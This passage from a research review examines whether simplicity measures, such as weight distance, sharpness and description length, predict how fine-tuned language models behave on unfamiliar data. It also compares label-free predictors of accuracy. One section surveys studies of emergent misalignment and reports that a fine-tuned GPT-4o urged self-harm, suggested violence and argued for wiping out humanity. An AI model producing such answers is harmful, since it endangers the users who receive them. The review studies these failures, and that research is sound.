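Favouring small weight changes makes the classifier rely on whichever feature the base model represents most strongly. This helps if the feature is the right one, as CLIP's features were for sketches and paintings, but does harm if it is a shortcut. The weights move the same distance in both cases, so that distance can't be used to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

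The example also shows why staying close to the base model's weights helps most against forgetting. The base model already has the abilities in question, and a model whose weights don't change keeps all of them. But BERT can't label entailments before fine-tuning, so it has no correct behaviour on HANS to preserve, and a small change to its weights might produce either the rule or the shortcut.

Comparisons between learning rates also cover a much wider range of distances than comparisons between finished models with the same settings. A very high learning rate can overwrite most of what a base model knows, while a very low one leaves it nearly intact. The BERT copies all had the same learning rate and number of steps, so they probably moved similar distances but differed in direction. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, supports this view. *Distance Is Not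 Enough* (2026) found that a model's resistance to relearning the removed knowledge depended on which weights had moved as well as how far.

### Local measurements and long training runs

Sharpness describes only the immediate surroundings of a model's weights. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, show that such local information can be misleading over a whole training run. They fine-tuned current models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights using LoRA and tracked whether the models forgot particular facts. For each fact, they measured the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the best alternative. They then shifted the weights slightly in eight directions to see how the margin changed.

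The responses predicted the effects of further small nudges almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions about forgetting based on these responses failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change about 18 times larger than any for which the researchers had checked the responses.

Su and Zhang then used the responses to bound the probability that a fact would be forgotten during a run. A simplified bound that assumed constant responses failed in 14 of 112 experimental conditions. For the complete bound, they also measured how much the responses changed along a trial run, and certified a fact only if that change was smaller than the fact's distance from a boundary near zero margin. This bound held in every condition. Local measurements can therefore be informative if researchers also check how quickly those measurements go out of date,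 a check that an ordinary sharpness score does not include.

Few studies have tested sharpness directly on current language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed the correlation between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA. Da Silva and colleagues also used the old BERT copies to test their improved measure on language. Nobody has yet repeated the HANS comparison with many fine-tuned copies of a recent model.

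A test of whether weight norms or flatness predict behaviour on new kinds of data would need several unfamiliar datasets. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo2 and OPT, two families of open language models, through fine-tuning and tested them on multiple out-of-distribution datasets. After controlling for performance on familiar data, they found that performance on one unfamiliar dataset correlated positively with performance on another in some models and negatively in others. A sharpness score or a weight norm ranks models in a single order, so if the models rank differently on two test sets, it can't predict both rankings correctly.

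## Can simplicity explain broad changes in behaviour after narrow fine-tuning?

A model that fails on HANS is still doing the task it learned, only badly. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on questions that have nothing to do with the task. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers on other subjects. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. They called the effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data and that is not just a loss of ability. This definition excludes a model that is trained on bad medical advice and then gives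 more of it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the original results. After training on 6,000 examples, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course. But in Nadaf's own runs with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the security-course version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the ordinary version (1.8% to 5.2%).

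### Why the bounds do not apply

Fine-tuning of this kind minimises the model's loss on the answers in the training data. The bounds limit this loss only on similar coding requests, so they do not cover the model's answer to a question about boredom. Even on coding requests, the loss measures how well the model predicts the given code, not whether its answers do harm, so a low loss on this dataset means that the model has become good at writing insecure code.

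A guarantee about harmful answers would require testing the model on relevant held-out questions and judging whether each answer is harmful. If a finished model gave no harmful answers to 320 questions drawn independently from some source, we could be 95% confident that its rate of harmful answers on that source is below 1%, regardless of the length of its adaptor.

### What a description-length explanation would have to show

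Simplicity might still explain why the change spreads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) explains that, on this view, narrow fine-tuning data are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. For example, training on archaic bird names moved models towards a 19th-century persona.

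This idea can be expressed in code lengths. Suppose a base model already represents a harmful adviser, and switching to that character takes 20 bits. Restricting the harm to medicine takes another 12. The broad rule (20 bits) and the restricted rule (32 bits) fit a dataset of bad medical advice equally well, so an MDL learner chooses the broad one and gives harmful advice on every subject. If the data covered four subjects, the restricted rule would have to list all four, and the broad rule's advantage would grow.

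The numbers are invented, and a different code could reverse the result by giving a 15-bit codeword to "incompetent doctor". The explanation is therefore informative only if researchers fix the code before they know which rule the model learned. Otherwise, they could choose a code that makes that rule the simpler one. They also need to find both solutions, with equal training loss, and measure the length of each. If the losses differ, the model may have learned the broad rule only because it fitted the data better. Finally, they need to use the lengths to predict which models or datasets will show the effect before testing the behaviour.

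Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, came close to meeting these requirements in a small experiment. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules. One rule accepts only properly nested brackets, and the other accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data contained no strings that distinguish the rules, such as "))((". They measured the complexity of each solution by its local learning coefficient, which counts the directions in weight space that affect the loss. They then considered extra training strings that both rules label the same way, and estimated which of these would make one solution more complex.

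Models trained on the original data scored 31% on average on the strings that distinguish the rules, for which the nesting rule gives the correct answers. Adding strings expected to make the nesting rule more complex lowered this to 0.4%, and all 100 retrained models used the counting rule. Adding strings expected to make the counting rule more complex raised the score to 50%. But these strings lowered the measured complexity of the nesting rule, so the second prediction came true for an unexpected reason. The added strings may also have affected training in ways the coefficient does not measure.

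### Measuring length in language models

Tools exist for a similar test on language models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes measuring the length of a program that adapts a base model to a task, including any weights and data the program uses. This length is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible program. If the shortest known programs take 500 bits for a broad solution and 800 for a narrow one, an undiscovered narrow program could still be shorter than both.

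David, Caillon and Allauzen (*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, 2026) compress LoRA adaptors to find the smallest file that preserves 90% of what fine-tuning gained on held-out data. For the same maths data, the smallest file took 0.41 bits per adaptor value with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 with its maths-trained relative, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Which dataset needed the fewest bits also depended on the base model. File size depends on the compression method too, so a researcher would have to choose one method in advance and compare solutions on the same base model.

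David and colleagues also trained an adaptor on maths problems paired with worked solutions to other problems. After heavy compression, this adaptor kept 97% of the base model's accuracy on harder maths, while an uncompressed adaptor trained on the correct solutions kept 44%. David and colleagues say this result does not establish a general link between shorter adaptors and better out-of-distribution behaviour. Much of the benefit came from compression shrinking the update, which brings the model closer to the base model. They did not compare narrow and broad misalignment.

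### Searching for a narrower solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find solutions that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for varying the learning rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Another language model assigned the alignment scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

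The largest advantage in such a pair was 14 points on 24 questions from a set about harmful topics, but 1.5 points on all 320 questions, so most of the apparent exceptions were probably noise. On the full set, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so the runs with lower loss, which a bound on the training task would have favoured, tended to behave worse.

We would expect this result if the broad solution were simpler. But the schedules may also have led training along much the same path, never coming near a narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues cite more direct support from Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, though they judged this by efficiency and stability, which are not measured in bits.

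Narrower solutions exist. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others. They transformed these two rates to stretch out values near 0% and 100%. When they trained all layers, the rates were closely related, and roughly the same line fitted them across models. Changing the rank of the LoRA adaptor or the penalty on large weights shifted the slope of this line by at most 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28. Models trained this way could learn the unsafe advice well while giving unsafe advice less often on other subjects.

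Training only the first three layers gave a steeper line than training only the last three, in all ten pairs of subjects. Both methods trained three layers, so the number of trained parameters can't explain the difference. The choice of layers mattered only for unsafe advice, though. Models trained to flatter users did so about as often on other subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models with similar rates of unsafe answers on the training subject, but did not match their training losses or measure their description lengths.

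### Flat directions and fast reversals

If a harmful persona were easy to switch on because the loss hardly changed in its direction, the local learning coefficient should be lower there. Nadaf looked for such a flat direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted directions from the model's internal activity that distinguished a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and found that four unrelated topics shared many of them. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not produce a narrow solution.

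Nadaf found no flat direction in weight space. The loss rose quadratically along the directions associated with the harmful persona, and their total curvature was about seven times that of random directions, so flatness does not explain the effect in this model.

Another of Nadaf's results fits the code-length example better. Spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than Nadaf could attribute to merging separately trained models or to the variety of the data. An MDL learner would behave this way, because a rule that lists four subjects is longer than one that covers everything. But Nadaf did not measure either length, and other ways of combining evidence from several subjects could have the same effect.

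Reversing a change in behaviour with a few examples does not reliably show that the change is simple, in the sense of having a short description. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and further risky training did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky training could misalign the model again.

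Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its robustness. They tested only one model, on eight questions with 50 answers each. Their result still raises the possibility that the model learned a rule that depends on the length of the answer. That rule might have a shorter description than either "harmful everywhere" or "harmful about money", so comparing the description lengths of only those two could miss the simplest rule.

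### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. On their account, fine-tuning changes a model's answers most on prompts that the base model represents similarly to the training prompts. They tested this on 12 combinations of model and dataset, using 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the base model's internal activity was from its average on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another model score how harmful its answers were.

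The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Distance probably predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well than this correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to the training data. For insecure code, open-endedness did not explain the pattern.

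Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. The advice versions caused more misalignment, and the difference between the formats averaged 52.5%. This further supports the distance account, which would predict the result because the test questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code.

They also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of prompting a base model to be evil. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness on an unfiltered set of prompts:

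| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona. The results for OLMo are less clear, because telling that model to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. Distance also failed to predict how the answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts predicted these changes better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75.

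Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship for individual questions. A predictor based on the model's activity on each question before fine-tuning explained 22% to 52% of the variation in harmlessness scores afterwards. They fitted it to the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions and tested it on others, so it requires some results from after fine-tuning. It may also partly identify questions that any model is prone to answer harmfully.

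These findings count against the crudest simplicity explanation, in which the model learns to be equally harmful everywhere. The model could still have learned a short rule whose effect weakens further from the training data, but a simplicity account would have to specify that rule in advance and predict what kind of harm would result. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Some models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours had increased. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

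None of these studies compared the code lengths of a narrow and a broad solution with the same training loss. A researcher might be able to get the narrow solution by training only the last layers and the broad one by training all layers. They could then compress both with one method chosen beforehand, and check whether the difference in length predicts how far the behaviour spreads in new models and datasets. The result would support simplicity as an explanation only if the lengths predicted this spread better than the distance between the training data and the test questions does.

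## Which other measurements predict performance on new data?

A simplicity proxy is worth computing only if it adds information that easier or more direct measurements don't provide. The most direct measurement is accuracy on a labelled sample of the new inputs. With 200 labelled examples, a developer can estimate a model's accuracy to within about seven percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever its description length. That is easily enough to distinguish the BERT copy that got 66% of HANS's swapped pairs right from a copy that got none. Other measurements matter mainly when labels are too expensive or the new inputs aren't yet known.

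### Agreement between fine-tuned models

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Disagreement on unlabelled inputs is therefore evidence of error. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both models may have made the same mistake. A method called agreement-on-the-line tries to correct for this by comparing agreement on new inputs with agreement on familiar ones:

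1. Fine-tune several models on the same task and measure their accuracy on labelled in-distribution data.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they agree on in-distribution inputs and how often they agree on the new inputs. Neither figure requires labels.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the two agreement rates.
4. Use the same line to convert each model's in-distribution accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy on the new inputs.

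The last step relies on an observed regularity, not a theorem. On many datasets, accuracy and agreement follow lines with the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}})+b,\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{old}})+b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and it stretches out values near 0% and 100%. Suppose pairs of models that agree on 90% of the old inputs agree on 80% of the new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of the old inputs agree on 70% of the new ones. The line then gives an estimated accuracy of about 74% on the new data for a model with 84% accuracy on the old data.

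Fine-tuned copies of one base model might be too similar for this method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes tests of three ways to make them differ, using fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT models. The table shows the average error of the estimates, as a percentage of the true score. The first two columns are for question answering on unfamiliar kinds of text, and the third is for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, both natural language inference datasets.

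| What differed between the runs | Reddit posts | Amazon reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights of the final layer | 3.5% | 6.3% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 9.6% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Choice of a random 10% of the training data | 13.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

Among runs of a single base model, only varying the random starting weights of the final layer gave reliable results. Runs that differed in other ways agreed too often on the new inputs, which made the new data look easier than they were. Mixing in different base models, including Llama-2-7B, also worked. With both kinds of variety, the error was 2% to 3% on SNLI and 2% to 7% on question answering. The line added little on SNLI, where using the raw agreement rate as the estimate gave an error of 2.5%. On question answering, the same raw estimate was off by 23% to 27%.

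The researchers reported these errors only for datasets where the agreement rates fitted a line closely ($R^2$ above 0.95). A poor fit is a useful warning that the method doesn't apply. The method was also unreliable for base models without fine-tuning, and the researchers left long written answers to future work.

HANS would be hard for this method even if the fit were good. The simplest form of the method estimates a model's score on new data from its in-distribution accuracy alone, and the 100 BERT copies are within 1.2 percentage points of each other on MNLI. With the line from the example above, their estimated scores would also differ by only about one point, whereas their real scores on one HANS category differ by 50 points. Agreement can also be high when every copy is wrong. No copy scored above 4% on the passive sentences where word overlap gives the wrong answer, so any two copies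 must agree on at least 92% of them.

### Shared errors and cheaper estimates

Such shared errors are common in newer models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

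Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the effect as a formula. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, 1% of false claims are accepted by both. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.7%. Agreement-on-the-line can still work when models share errors, as long as those errors have a similar effect on old and new inputs. This condition fails if the models rely on a shortcut that works on the old data but not on the new data.

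One model's repeated answers can also agree and be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On many graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48% of these questions.

A confidence threshold needs only one fine-tuned model. The developer sets the threshold so that the share of in-distribution examples with higher confidence matches the model's accuracy, then uses the share of new inputs above it to estimate accuracy on those inputs. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with agreement and eight other label-free methods on 29 datasets, two of them text. It scored each method on each dataset by the rank correlation between estimated and true performance across many models. Agreement, which requires extra models,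 did only slightly better than the confidence threshold, scoring 0.81 against 0.75 on Amazon reviews and 0.82 against 0.81 on online comments.

Both methods did much worse on three image datasets where a misleading feature usually accompanied the right label in training. In the face dataset, most blond people in the training set were women, and the test set consisted of blond men. Agreement had a correlation of 0.16 on that test set, and the confidence threshold had a correlation of 0.39. On chest X-rays, agreement had a correlation of −0.53. Yu, Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the misleading features, because the methods worked on subgroups of another dataset that lacked them. HANS also breaks a correlation that held in training, so these results are a better guide to HANS than the results on the two text datasets.

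### A weight distance that depends on the new inputs

The distance between a fine-tuned model and its base is a single number, whatever inputs the model will face. Projection Norm is also a distance between weights, but its value depends on the new inputs. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, compute it in three steps:

1. Label the new inputs with the fine-tuned model's own answers.
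2. Start again from the base weights and fine-tune on these labels, which gives weights $\tilde\theta$.
3. Measure the distance $\|\theta_{\text{ref}}-\tilde\theta\|$ to a reference model, fine-tuned from the same base weights on an equal number of real training examples.

A large distance between the original and retrained weights suggests a high error rate, because the distance grows as the new inputs overlap less with the directions in which the model has learned something. For example, suppose a linear model has learned the weights $(1,0)$ from inputs that vary only in their first feature. If the new inputs vary in the same way, retraining on the model's answers gives $(1,0)$ again, and the distance is zero. If the new inputs are all multiples of $(0.6,0.8)$, the smallest weights that reproduce the answers are $(0.36,0.48)$, at a distance of 0.8. But the distance does not depend on the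 true labels, so it would be the same if every correct answer on the new data were reversed.

Projection Norm explained 97% of the variation in test error on artificially corrupted photographs. The results for language were much weaker. Yu, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on about a dozen other inference datasets, including HANS. Projection Norm explained 60% of the variation, compared with 52% for the confidence threshold. By rank correlation, it did no better than the entropy of the model's predictions (0.73 for both), which can be computed without retraining. Projection Norm also needs a fair number of inputs. On one image task, the share of variation it explained fell from 94% with 1,000 unlabelled images to 47% with 100.

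These correlations compare test sets for a given model, so they show that Projection Norm can help to identify a hard dataset. They don't show that it can pick out the BERT copies that fail on HANS, which would require comparing models on the same test set. Projection Norm might be able to do this, because a copy that relies on word overlap labels nearly every HANS pair as an entailment, and a model retrained on those labels could end up far from the reference.

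For HANS, though, there is an easier way to find these copies, which is to count how often each one answers "entailment". This requires knowing the true proportion of entailments, but no labelling of individual pairs or measuring of weights. In HANS, half of the pairs are entailments. A copy that scores 5% where word overlap misleads and at least 93% where it doesn't must answer "entailment" for at least 94% of the pairs, so it must be wrong on at least 44%. A copy that scores 55% on the misleading pairs answers "entailment" for about 70%.

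### Barriers between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the same BERT copies by mixing their weights. For two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they measured the MNLI loss at points on the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

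$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\left[L(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right].$$

If both copies have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway point has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is at least 0.3. This measure can miss a bump in the middle of a path. If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3, rises to 0.45, falls to 0.3 and returns to 0.5, it never exceeds the losses at the ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any section of the path and is about 0.15 in this example.

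Copies with high scores on the word-overlap part of HANS could be mixed with each other without a large barrier, and so could copies with low scores. But there was a barrier between the two groups, as if each occupied its own basin in the loss surface. Grouping the copies by convexity gap on MNLI data alone gave two clusters, and a copy's position relative to them predicted its word-overlap score much better than its sharpness did. The same approach worked for models that detect duplicate questions, tested on questions with rearranged words.

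Neither basin was better on all of HANS. Copies in the larger basin handled word overlap better but tended to use the constituent shortcut, which treats any complete phrase of the premise as implied. Basin membership predicted little about the subsequence shortcut. The basins also differed in MNLI performance, so they may partly reflect differences that an ordinary test would reveal. A developer also still needs to test a few of the models on labelled examples to find out which basin goes with which behaviour.

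Juneja and colleagues also tracked the clusters of duplicate-question models during training. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster stayed there, so it might be possible to identify bad runs early and stop them. They also found that the plain distance between the weights of two fine-tuned copies behaved much like the convexity gap. Weight distances between copies can thus be informative, even though a copy's distance from the base model does not show the direction in which its weights moved.

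### What newer work on basins adds

A barrier between two current models is not enough to show that they use different rules. Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its answers, and can create a barrier between two equivalent models. Juneja and colleagues checked for this and found that their copies needed no reordering. However, *BUMP* (2026) cites a later study (2025) that connected transformers by accounting for a broader class of weight changes that leave a model's answers the same.

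*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that basins become more pronounced as models grow. Within a basin, a model's benchmark scores stay the same, and outside it the model quickly loses its abilities. But the paper describes the basin around one model at a time, which doesn't show that different fine-tuning runs end up in different basins.

The closest test on larger models is by Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*. They trained LoRA adaptors for three models with eight or nine billion weights, some on English data and some on translations of it. They then mixed each English adaptor with one for another language and measured accuracy in that language. Most pairs were connected for inference and question answering, but the pairs they analysed for maths were not.

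These results explain transfer between languages more than they predict it. Lee and colleagues call two adaptors connected only if the English one also performs as well as the other, so their definition already includes successful transfer. Measuring the path and training the target-language adaptor both require labelled examples in the target language. The maths result rests on four of 27 combinations of model and language, because in the rest the target-language adaptor did worse than the original model. In two of those four, there was a barrier even though both adaptors performed about equally well, so a barrier did not always accompany poor transfer.

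### Comparing what happens inside the models

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers where the BERT copies diverge. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap part of HANS, joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another, and tested the result on MNLI. Joining them in the first three-quarters of the network lowered accuracy only slightly. When the join came later, accuracy dropped clearly if the copies were from different groups, but hardly at all if they were from the same group. A statistical comparison of the copies' internal activity on MNLI sentences also separated the groups in the late layers. Brown and colleagues chose the groups by HANS score and did not try to recover them without those scores.

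More recently, researchers have tried to predict behaviour from a single model's internals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets that fitted both a nesting rule and a counting rule, a setup Wang and Murfet also used in their study of complexity. They looked for attention heads (components that select which earlier symbols to use) whose attention on training-like strings tracked where the nesting was violated. Models with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. A similar pattern predicted which grammatical rule 79 other models would use to turn statements into questions.

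The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, some models became better at applying the nesting rule. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses features that do have a causal role to predict whether a language model's answers are correct, and these predicted errors better than non-causal features. A measurement can therefore usefully predict behaviour without explaining it, but a causal feature may be a safer choice.

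In the bracket experiments, the effect of favouring simpler networks, in the sense of smaller weights, depended on depth. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting but otherwise identical one- and three-layer models more likely to learn counting.

Some evidence from image models counts against preferring simpler representations. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions the images of each class spread over inside a network, giving more weight to directions that matter for telling classes apart. Networks that compressed each class into fewer directions did worse when their features were reused for unfamiliar classes. This measure predicted the results more reliably than in-distribution accuracy and required no data from the new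 task. It has not yet been shown to do the same for fine-tuned language models.

The methods differ most in what a developer must have before using them:

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample | Labels for some new inputs | Accuracy on inputs from the same source | Does not cover other sources |
| Confidence threshold | In-distribution labels, unlabelled new inputs | Accuracy on the new inputs | Confident mistakes caused by shortcuts |
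| Agreement-on-the-line | In-distribution labels, unlabelled new inputs, several varied fine-tuned runs | Accuracy of each run on the new inputs | Shared errors, poor linear fit, models without fine-tuning |
| Projection Norm | About 1,000 unlabelled new inputs, retraining from the base weights | Which test sets are harder for a model | Weak results on language, blind to changes in the correct labels |
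| Loss basins | In-distribution labels, many fine-tuned runs, test labels for a few of them | Which shortcut a run relies on | Missed the subsequence shortcut, barriers without a difference in accuracy |
| Representation comparison | In-distribution inputs, other runs whose behaviour is known | Which runs a model resembles | Tested on old BERT copies with known scores |
| Attention patterns | In-distribution inputs, a list of candidate rules | Which rule a model will apply | Tested only on small models and artificial tasks |
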